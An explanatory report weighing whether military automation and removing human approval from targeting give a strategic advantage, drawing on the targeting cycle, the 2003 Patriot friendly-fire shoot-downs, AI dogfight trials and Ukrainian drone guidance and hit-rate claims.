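# Whether military automation and reduced human control give a strategic advantage

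## Levels of human control and what counts as an advantage

Military automation means giving machines work that soldiers and staff officers used to do, such as spotting targets, deciding whether to attack them, steering weapons or drafting plans. Armed forces have automated parts of this work for decades. The current debate is about whether a machine may decide to use force without a person's approval, and whether armed forces that give up that approval fight better. Governments are already putting money and senior officers behind the view that they do. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

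At its simplest, the dispute is about speed versus judgement. One side holds that a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. Al Carns, the British armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that commanders must be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries will not accept the same limits (relayed in in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, 2026). Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that other NATO members are debating similar changes. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that software can cut the time a force needs to observe and make sense of a situation almost to nothing, but that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides. The article limits this argument to decisions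 in which the difference in speed between attack and defence settles the outcome, and it starts with cyber operations because lives are less directly at stake there.

Supporters of human approval hold that it lets a force stop itself before it hits the wrong thing, wastes munitions or starts a war that nobody ordered. Ramos (2026), a veteran of a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that relying too heavily on automated systems makes accidents, misjudgements and unintended escalation more likely. However, she only partly supports this position, because she also thinks that putting a human in the loop gives a false sense of security.

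### Where a person can drop out of the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to assessing the result of the strike. American forces divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The US Department of Defense describes each step in *JP 3-60* (2018), its joint targeting doctrine, which it has since revised.

Suppose a mobile rocket launcher drives out of a wood. In the find step, a sensor picks up something that may be a target. In the fix step, analysts use more sensors to identify and precisely locate it, and estimate how long it will stay exposed. In the track step, they follow it, and if they lose it they will probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again. The decision whether to strike comes in the fourth step, called "target". Staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of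 war and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to anyone nearby, choose a weapon, clear the area of friendly forces and get approval. A unit then engages the launcher, and somebody assesses whether the strike worked and whether to repeat it.

A machine can take over any of these steps. Software that watches video for movement replaces a person at the find step, and few people object to that. The stakes are higher at the fix step, because if a classifier labels a lorry as a launcher, everyone who acts afterwards relies on that mistake. Most talk of "removing the human" concerns the fourth step, the approval. But an officer can keep the approval and still depend on a machine for everything he knows about the target. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reported that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance,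 told members of the US Congress in September 2026, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

How much the delay for human approval matters depends on how long the target stays exposed. Suppose the other steps take *a* minutes, approval takes *h* minutes and the target stays exposed for *w* minutes. Waiting for approval loses the target only when *w* is between *a* and *a* + *h*. A bridge doesn't move, so an hour of deliberation makes almost no difference. A mobile launcher may be hidden again in ten minutes, and an incoming missile leaves a ship's crew only seconds to respond.

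A force can also make *h* smaller without removing the person. The US Department of Defense advises commanders who face fleeting targets to decide as much as possible in advance, run steps in parallel, and give authority to whichever headquarters has the best information. The crew of an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete the first five steps themselves, with a much shorter approval. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, likewise recommends changes in process, culture and delegated authority alongside new technology. So anyone who claims that a force must drop human approval to keep up has to show that faster approval would not have been enough.

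### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person keeps. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement or decision before the machine acts. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene during the action. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* gives nearly the same definitions. The phrases are used more in public debate than in American law or policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

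An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The term covers both weapons that a person monitors (human on the loop) and weapons that no one monitors (human out of the loop).

The phrases describe one step at one moment better than they describe a whole weapon, as some old weapons show. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office responsible for autonomous weapons policy under President Biden, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. His main example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that picks out the threats and shoots at them, which moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop.

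Horowitz's other example is a missile that homes on radar. A pilot launches it in the belief that an enemy radar is a legitimate target. The missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises it after launch, and the radar might be on the roof of a school. The pilot was in the loop only for the decision to fire. American policy does not automatically class such a missile as autonomous, on the reasoning that an operator chose the target beforehand.

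Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* counts land and sea mines, which are older still, as very simple autonomous weapons with a mechanical trigger. Kahn traces a line from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated the release point for the bombardier, through laser-guided bombs to satellite-guided ones that need only coordinates. Her line ends with weapons whose operator defines a set of targets and an area, and leaves the search to the machine. These weapons are new in how much the last human decision leaves open. A Phalanx shoots at things flying towards a ship, whereas a weapon that searches a district for tanks, as some now can, has to tell a tank from everything else there, perhaps long after anyone last looked.

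Removing human control can also make a system safer. Kahn cites the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The computer outperforms expert pilots at this task, but a catapult launch is the same every time, and no enemy is trying to make the computer misjudge it.

Autonomy in a weapon differs from automation in a headquarters. A decision-support system is software that sorts data, proposes targets or drafts plans for a person to approve. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* examines a planned British system that would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the services. Such software can change who gets attacked without any weapon becoming autonomous. At Barisha in Syria in 2019, an American system called Maven picked out a vehicle that the people watching had missed,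 and the commander on the ground called in a strike on it. Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) recounts the case from The Intercept. A person made the decision, so by the usual labels a human was in the loop.

The possible gains also differ. An autonomous weapon can save seconds just before impact or operate without a radio link. Automation in a headquarters can save hours of staff work, though some of that saving may come from data-sharing that involves no AI. RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* holds that integrating systems into a coherent architecture has mattered more to Ukraine's operational successes than AI and automation have. Existing rules are poorly suited to headquarters software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that policies centred on the weapon are harder to apply when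 the autonomy is in the planning or in a network that links many weapons.

### Three levels of advantage

"Advantage" can mean success at three levels. The lowest is winning an engagement, such as by destroying a launcher or protecting a ship from a missile. The next is winning a campaign, a series of operations that takes ground, breaks an army or closes a sea lane. The highest is a better political outcome, which includes winning the war on acceptable terms or deterring an opponent from attacking because he expects to lose more than he would gain. Only this last level is strategic in the full sense. Officials who claim that automation gives a decisive edge often use evidence about engagements to support conclusions about political outcomes.

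Success at one level may not carry over to the next if the target mattered less than it seemed. According to an assessment published by RUSI in November 2026, Ukraine's destruction of the Kerch road bridge embarrassed Moscow but would probably have only a local military effect, because Russia had already adapted its southern supply routes. A successful attack can also hinder the wider plan. In an example from the US Department of Defense, a commander wants to stop enemy flights from an airfield that his own side intends to use later. A crew that destroys the runway would stop the flights but set back the campaign by leaving its own side without a runway it needs.

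American planners distinguish the direct effect of an attack from second-order effects, such as damage to civilians and their property, and higher-order effects, such as the diplomatic consequences of that damage. These indirect effects can help or harm the attacker. Heavy losses, for example, may demoralise an enemy force until it surrenders in large numbers. A faster cycle produces more helpful and more harmful effects, but speed alone does not improve the ratio between them.

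A force can weaken deterrence by becoming better at fighting. Kallenborn describes a hypothetical network of unmanned vessels and sensors that finds every submarine carrying nuclear missiles. The network would threaten the ability to retaliate, on which nuclear deterrence depends, and a state that feared losing its submarines might act early. Kallenborn doubts that such a network would work that well. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* argues that machines can fly and shoot better than humans, but that deterrence still relies on people imagining what comes next.

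### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare a force with and without the human step, keeping its weapons, sensors, training and mission the same. Both versions would face an opponent who learns. The test would count bad attacks as well as good ones and track the results after the engagement ends.

Some simple arithmetic shows what the test has to measure. Let *q* be the share of proposed attacks that are mistaken, and *r* the share of those mistakes that the human step stops. Let *l* be the share of sound attacks that the force loses because the person was slow or wrongly refused. If a sound attack is worth *V* and a mistaken one costs *C*, the human step pays for itself when

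*q* × *r* × *C* > (1 − *q*) × *l* × *V*

Suppose that one proposal in ten is wrong, that the reviewer catches half of the errors, and that review loses a tenth of the sound attacks. Review is then worth keeping if a mistaken attack does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a sound one does good. For a ship under missile attack, the figures might look more like one error in a hundred, with the reviewer still catching half of the errors but review losing nine sound shots in ten. A mistake would then have to do about 178 times as much harm as a good shot does good before review made sense, which is why navies accepted automatic guns long ago. These numbers are invented, but they show why a single answer for all of warfare is unlikely. Advocates of speed believe that *l*, the share of sound attacks lost to review, is large and growing, while their critics believe that *C*, the harm from a mistaken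 attack, is large once it includes political damage and escalation. If reviewers approve whatever appears on the screen, *r*, the share of errors they catch, is close to zero, and review delays attacks while preventing almost no mistakes.

The opponent can change every term. For example, he can put out decoys, which raises *q*, or keep his launchers moving, which raises *l*. A trial against an opponent who has not yet adjusted mostly measures the effect of surprising him.

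In war, automation faces a real opponent and real stakes, but its effect is hard to isolate because several things usually change at once. The Maven software reached Somalia in December 2017. Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm, counted 64 strikes there attributed to American forces over the previous two years and 153 over the next two. Documented civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike. Banner and Backbone lists other changes that The Intercept found in the same period: the United States loosened its targeting rules, declared part of the country an area of active hostilities, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used private contractors more widely. Any of these, rather than Maven, could have caused the rise. Letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes also changed human control directly, without automation.

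Militaries also keep poor wartime records of the errors that the comparison depends on. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the British defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans for more autonomy. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general found that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting (Military Times). A force that does not count its mistaken attacks cannot estimate *q*, so it cannot determine the value of its reviewers.

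Exercises come closer to the design, since organisers can run one scenario twice with the same staff and change only the requirement for human approval. But the opponent is usually a team of colleagues with a few days and a rulebook, and there are no frightened civilians or foreign governments deciding whether to retaliate. Weapons tests share some of these weaknesses. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires realistic trials against adversaries who adapt. This is a demanding standard, but a trial can meet it by showing that the weapon works, without a second run in which a person approves each shot.

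Doctrine is evidence of what a force permits and where its officers expect to lose time, but it contains no results. The US Department of Defense warns its planners not to assume that a capability expected to work in one set of circumstances will work as well in others, because small changes in how a force attacks a target can alter the effect.

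## Faster reaction than a human can manage

The argument from speed began in air combat. John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist, set it out in briefings from the 1970s onwards. He described a fight as a contest between two sides that each repeat four steps: observe what is happening, orient (work out what it means), decide and act.

"Getting inside" an opponent's cycle means finishing your own steps before he finishes his, so that he responds to a situation that no longer exists. If one pilot needs four seconds for a full cycle and the other needs six, the slower pilot acts on information that is six seconds old, and the other aircraft has already turned. He notices that his move has failed, starts again and is late again. After a few rounds he is only reacting to surprises. Boyd considered orientation the most important step, because a pilot who misreads the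 situation gains nothing by deciding quickly, and this view fits less easily with the case for automation.

In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, applied the argument to whole armed forces. Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that they came under concentrated artillery fire within minutes of switching on a radio. Work also described two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that dealt with unfamiliar enemy signals. Previously, a pilot who met such a signal flew home, engineers studied it, and a countermeasure might follow later. The programmes aimed to let software work out a response during the same flight. In Boyd's terms, this speeds up orientation, and it could save far more time than skipping an approval would. Work wanted only humans to decide on lethal force, but he allowed an exception for machines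 that protect a force under attack.

Missile defence is a simpler case than Boyd's duel because the defender only has to react in time, not disrupt an opponent's plan.

### A time budget for one missile

A missile detected 30 km away arrives in 100 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. At 1,000 metres per second it arrives in 30 seconds. Detection at 30 km is realistic for a missile that skims the sea, because the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is about that close.

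The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they must destroy the missile at least 3 km from the ship, that the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a track, and that identification takes another 10. An interceptor averaging 600 metres per second needs 5 seconds to cover the 3 km. The time left for human approval, *h*, is then

*h* = (*R* − *d*) / *v* − *t* − *d* / *u*

where *R* is the detection distance, *d* the closest acceptable point of interception, *v* the missile's speed, *t* the time for tracking and identification, and *u* the interceptor's speed.

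| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it is 3 km away | 90 s | 27 s |
| Tracking | 5 s | 5 s |
| Identification | 10 s | 10 s |
| Interceptor flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Left for approval | 70 s | 7 s |

In seventy seconds, an officer can check a track against a flight plan and ask a colleague, but in seven he can do little more than press a button and perhaps notice something badly wrong. If four of the faster missiles arrive together and he takes them one at a time, he has less than two seconds for each. An attacker can create this problem deliberately by firing a salvo.

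Even without human approval, the crew may not have time for a second shot if the first misses. Suppose they need 3 seconds to see that it has missed. Against the slower missile, they would still have 58 seconds for approval. Against the faster one, the first interceptor would have to meet the missile 11 km out, which it cannot do even with no approval step. The crew could instead fire two interceptors at once or detect the missile earlier. Each extra 10 km of detection range adds ten seconds against the faster missile, more than the entire approval time in the table. A radar aircraft overhead may therefore give the crew more time than an automatic mode would.

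These figures are invented, but real time limits can be as short. Slides on the Patriot air defence system from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list 20 seconds for detecting a launch, after which an officer still has to verify it and check the target's identity. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He is a leading critic of how the Army used Patriot's automatic mode, but he accepts that some attacks require such a mode. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who approve each shot or supervise the machine too closely.

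### Automatic modes on ships and in missile defence

Navies dealt with the shortage of time by having people make the decision earlier. The operator of a Phalanx gun can switch it to automatic before a missile comes into range. The gun's useful range is about 1.5 km, which a missile at 300 metres per second crosses in five seconds. The gun's radar follows both the target and the gun's own shells, and the computer corrects the aim as the gun fires, which no crew could do by hand in that time.

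Aegis, the US Navy's system for linking a ship's radars to its missiles, works at longer range and gives the crew more choice. They can approve each launch, or they can set conditions in advance, such as speed, height and heading, and let the system fire at any radar track that meets them. In this automatic mode, the captain decides what the system may fire at before the attack, when there is time to consider which aircraft are likely to be nearby. The captain can also narrow the conditions or switch the mode off.

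Israel's Iron Dome automates the decision not to fire at some rockets. Its computer predicts where each incoming rocket will land, and according to Work, the system does not fire at those that will fall on open ground. This saves time and also interceptors, which would run out sooner if the system fired at every rocket.

These tasks suit machines for reasons beyond speed. Once a rocket's engine stops burning, a computer can calculate its path. Few harmless objects fly low and fast straight at a warship. The target usually has nobody on board, so shooting at the wrong object often only wastes ammunition. By contrast, Kallenborn notes in *Swords and Shields* that software trained to recognise a tank on a sunny day may fail in fog, or when a tree covers part of the tank.

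He also observes that militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons for this kind of close defence. Such defence can still help an attacker, because automatic guns can protect an invading fleet from the defender's missiles. Speed therefore helps most clearly in protecting ships and bases, and it helps whichever side has the equipment.

### Computers against fighter pilots

Air combat is a harder test of Boyd's idea because the opponent reacts. In August 2020 DARPA held the last round of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters at close range with guns only. The programs fought each other, and the winner, built by a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot, who flew with a virtual-reality headset, in all five fights. The pilot lasted longer in the last one, after he changed his tactics.

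The simulation gave the software the exact position and speed of both aircraft, which a real fighter has to estimate from its sensors. The program also won with head-on gun attacks, which American pilots are not allowed to practise because they risk a collision. The result is good evidence that software can aim and manoeuvre faster than a skilled human when it has perfect information. The test is six years old, and researchers have since moved to real aircraft.

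DARPA and the US Air Force put such software into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments. The software first flew the aircraft in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of it. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The flights are evidence that software can fly a real fighter safely in a mock dogfight, but they don't show whether it can beat a human pilot, because officials did not disclose who won.

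Later trials have moved towards long-range missile combat. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let software from Helsing, a German defence company, fly a Gripen E fighter in three exercises, the last of them against another Gripen with a pilot on board. The software manoeuvred the Gripen E and signalled to its pilot when to fire, but nobody launched a real missile. In December 2025 an uncrewed Boeing MQ-28 destroyed a target drone over Australia with a real missile. The crew of a command aircraft authorised the shot, and this did not prevent the kill, but a target drone gives an attacker far more time than an enemy fighter would.

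None of these trials tested whether the software could tell friend from enemy. The other aircraft was already identified as the opponent, and no airliners or damaged friendly jets were crossing the area. The trials also didn't compare the same fight with and without a human approving each shot, so they cannot show how much of a disadvantage human approval creates. They mostly measure flying and aiming, which a force could automate while a person still decides whether to fire.

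### When the decision is not the bottleneck

Speeding up one step can shorten the whole cycle by no more than the time that step took. Suppose an artillery strike takes 40 minutes from first sighting to impact, and approval accounts for 4 of them. Removing the approval would cut the total time by 10 per cent. If approval took 30 minutes, removing it would cut the total from 40 minutes to 10, putting an enemy battery that moves every 15 minutes at much greater risk. Removing approval saves no time if the officer gives it while the gun crew are still loading.

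A force can be short of information rather than time. Launching faster does not help an air defence crew that cannot tell whose aircraft is approaching, because the crew will only make its mistake sooner. The best-documented case is the US Army's experience in Iraq in 2003.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit, during a nuclear war, when commanders would accept great risks. Patriot works lower down, among friendly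 aircraft. The Army initially instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because they had too little time to control each engagement themselves. The apparent success made the Army confident. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble, but nobody took up his warning. Over the next decade, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training.

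In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. The panel counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. But American units also fired on two allied aircraft.

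On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The crew fired in what they took to be self-defence and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes:

- The Army had programmed the computer to recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
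- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the radar's challenge by identifying the aircraft as friendly, probably had no power, and the airmen did not know.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

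Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three minutes from the computer's classification to the destruction of the aircraft. These figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The US Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The Ministry found that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have let it destroy their radar and kill them.

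After this, commanders tried to restore a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. The check failed because he did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and his order allowed the first available launcher to fire. The missile it fired hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to Hawley, the interceptor's seeker found the aircraft while searching for a ballistic missile.

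The Defense Science Board also pointed to the number of friendly aircraft in the air. During 30 days of fighting, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms relative to real targets. If it had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false targets alongside nine real ones. Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, when nearly everything on the screen is hostile, so it was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

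A fast automated system that loses its commanders' trust can end up slower than one in which a person approved shots from the start. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley judged that the order took Patriot out of action. The coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

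The Army added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators to question the computer's classification. In 2006 it also tested a larger battalion command post, because two people in a van could no longer run an engagement safely. Hawley's 2007 report records that the test again produced friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003, and ten years later he still found the training too short for such a complex system. The British reviewers recommended that every aircraft confirm its identification signal with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of transponder failure. Both measures make it less likely that a friendly aircraft will be shot down, without slowing the defender.

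A human decision might not have prevented the deaths. In the Tornado case a crew did decide to fire, partly because of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. People also make such mistakes when machines play a smaller part in the decision. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The strike group had just come under drone and cruise missile attack from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and such attacks had at times given sailors only seconds to decide (Fortune, 2024). *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigation still found the loss entirely avoidable and blamed rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's summary, republished by SeaWaves, adds that nobody on the cruiser challenged the error forcefully enough.

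It is unclear whether a March 2026 case was another Patriot-style failure. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American fighters to Kuwaiti air defences, but people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a piloted aircraft. If they are right, having a human in the cockpit did not prevent the mistake either. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the crew of the Gettysburg both mistook a friendly aircraft for a threat, and neither firing faster nor requiring a person's approval would have shown them whose aircraft it was.

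## Weapons that work without a radio link and with fewer operators

A Patriot crew may have too little time to decide, whereas the pilot of a small attack drone often has enough time but loses the connection and can no longer send the weapon orders. Faster approval cannot solve that problem, so this case for autonomy is stronger than most arguments about speed. The war between Russia and Ukraine has also produced far more evidence on this problem than any exercise could.

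### How jamming stops a drone, and how tracking gets round it

Most small attack drones in that war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, usually quadcopters that carry explosives. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers it into the target. This takes two radio links, one for commands and one for video. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies so the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. The command link is weakest near the target, because radio signals fade with the square of the distance. If the drone is 10 km from the pilot and 200 metres from a jammer of equal power, the noise it receives is 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's signal.

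A drone that loses contact either falls or carries on in a straight line, according to Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024). Portable Russian jammers cover a radius of 200–300 metres around valuable equipment, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A drone flying at 20 metres per second needs about 12 seconds to cross 250 metres of jamming. In that time a truck can turn off the road, and even a parked truck is easy to miss when nobody corrects for the wind.

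Radio control fails in other ways too. Hills block the signal as the drone descends, and Ukrainian units sometimes jam their own drones. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, which makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit.

Onboard tracking deals with all of these in the last stretch of the flight. The pilot finds the target on the screen while the link still works, marks it and flips a switch. One program then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame, while another steers the drone towards it. The drone no longer needs commands, so jamming them has no effect. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that demonstrated its module to CSIS, adds a neural network that keeps redrawing the target's outline as the view changes.

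The pilot has to mark the target before the drone enters the jammed area. CSIS found that Ukrainian systems recognise targets from about 1 km away in combat, which is well outside the range of a portable jammer, but larger jammers cover much more ground. One widely used system, the VGI-9, can hold its height, speed and direction through a jammed area, but the pilot needs the link back on the far side to choose a target.

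In this report's terms, the pilot is in the loop when choosing the target but out of the loop for the final seconds if jamming cuts the link. If a civilian car pulls up beside the truck in those seconds, the pilot cannot turn the drone away. This loss of control is small compared with that of the radar-homing missile described earlier, because the pilot has seen this particular truck.

### Following a target and finding one

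Searching for a target is much harder than following one. A drone that searches counts as an autonomous weapon system because it attacks something no person has looked at, while a drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked does not count as one.

Tracking is common in Ukraine in 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes target recognition and navigation aids as routine there. Ukrainian forces use more than 70 models of weapon with AI or machine vision, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). Use has grown quickly since 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and its factories built about two million drones of all kinds.

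The evidence for autonomous search is thin and contradictory. *Defining Autonomy* states that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish and that Russia has come closest with its V2U, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, claims that both sides have fielded such drones and that they have killed people. Neither work gives a number of attacks. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in 2025 that the two armies were adding limited machine-learning functions to their drones as a step towards fully AI-powered ones. The most cautious reading is that Russia has used some drones that search for targets on their own, that neither side depends on them, and that even Russian use of simple tracking is harder to measure than Ukrainian use.

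Automated navigation helps long-range drones reach their targets despite jamming. Ukrainian drones bound for Russian refineries must cross a strip about 60 km wide along the border where jamming makes satellite navigation fail. An onboard computer works out the drone's position by comparing the camera's view with stored maps and satellite images. The Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian refineries, flies parts of its route this way, but CSIS describes its final approach as mainly manual.

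Drones with a range of 30–200 km fall between these two classes. They home in on their targets semi-autonomously, and Ukraine has used them in large numbers against Russian supply convoys since late 2025. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that they have begun to shift the initiative towards Ukraine. That would be an advantage in the campaign as well as in single engagements, but these drones also fly much further than FPV drones, so it is hard to tell how much of their effect comes from guidance rather than range.

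### Where the 80 per cent figure came from

The 70–80 per cent hit rate often claimed for drones with autonomous guidance, compared with 10–20 per cent without it, began as a forecast. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, told Reuters that most FPV units were hitting targets with 30–50 per cent of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 per cent. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach about 80 per cent.

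The Christian Science Monitor repeated this as a prediction. But by October 2024 the news site Defensemirror.com, in *U.S. Based AI Firm Helps Ukraine Identify Russian Targets* (2024), reported 80 per cent as already achieved, up from 50 per cent earlier that year. It credited the Saker, a scout drone that identifies targets rather than steering into them.

The version that starts at 10–20 per cent comes from CSIS, whose researchers interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The researchers rely on agreement among several interviewees from military organisations and companies, and cite no trial or number of flights. The companies sell guidance modules and the officers want money to buy them, so both gain from a high figure. The interviewees may still be right, since they know the weapons well, but their figures are a shared estimate rather than a measurement.

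The baseline success rate is also doubtful. The same paper gives a rate of 10–15 per cent for most cheap FPV missions but 30–50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. A rise from 15 to 75 per cent is a fivefold gain, though CSIS itself puts the improvement at three to four times. The same software would not quite double the success rate of a skilled pilot who already hits 40 per cent of the time. The largest gain goes to units with poor pilots, which may matter most to an army that has to train thousands of pilots quickly.

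The reported success rate also depends on which flights are counted. If 30 drones in every 100 fail before a target comes into view, because of a bad battery, jamming on the way or a lack of anything to attack, perfect guidance cannot lift the overall success rate above 70 per cent. A company that counts only the drones that locked on to a target will report a much higher figure than a brigade that counts every drone it launched.

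The best later evidence is a test that Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 ran in September 2026. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly a drone 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Passing required two hits, and six companies passed, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*.

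With a hit rate of *p*, the chance of at least two hits in three attempts is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A drone with a 75 per cent hit rate would pass 84 per cent of the time, and one with a 15 per cent hit rate only 6 per cent of the time. The result is therefore consistent with the high figure and unlikely with a very low one. But the test was small, and if all seven systems had a true hit rate of 60 per cent, six or more would still pass almost a quarter of the time. The ministry reported no jamming or decoys in the scenario, and no piloted drones flying the same course for comparison.

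Figures from the front do not show what share of drones hit their targets. The ministry says that hits with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, but flying ten times as many guided drones would have produced the same rise with no change in accuracy. Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026) reported that Ukraine recorded 819,737 drone hits on video in 2025, but the ministry did not say how many drones it took to achieve them. Units earn points for each confirmed hit and spend them on equipment, so they have a good reason to film their hits but no similar incentive to count failures.

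### What a hit costs

If each drone hits with probability *p*, independently of the others, a unit needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. The table assumes a drone that costs $500 and uses Makarchuk's estimate of $150 for a simple guidance module. (The Fourth Law quoted $50–100 for its own.)

| | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot | 15% | 6.7 | 15 | $3,300 |
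| Skilled pilot | 40% | 2.5 | 5 | $1,250 |
| With guidance module | 75% | 1.3 | 2 | $870 |

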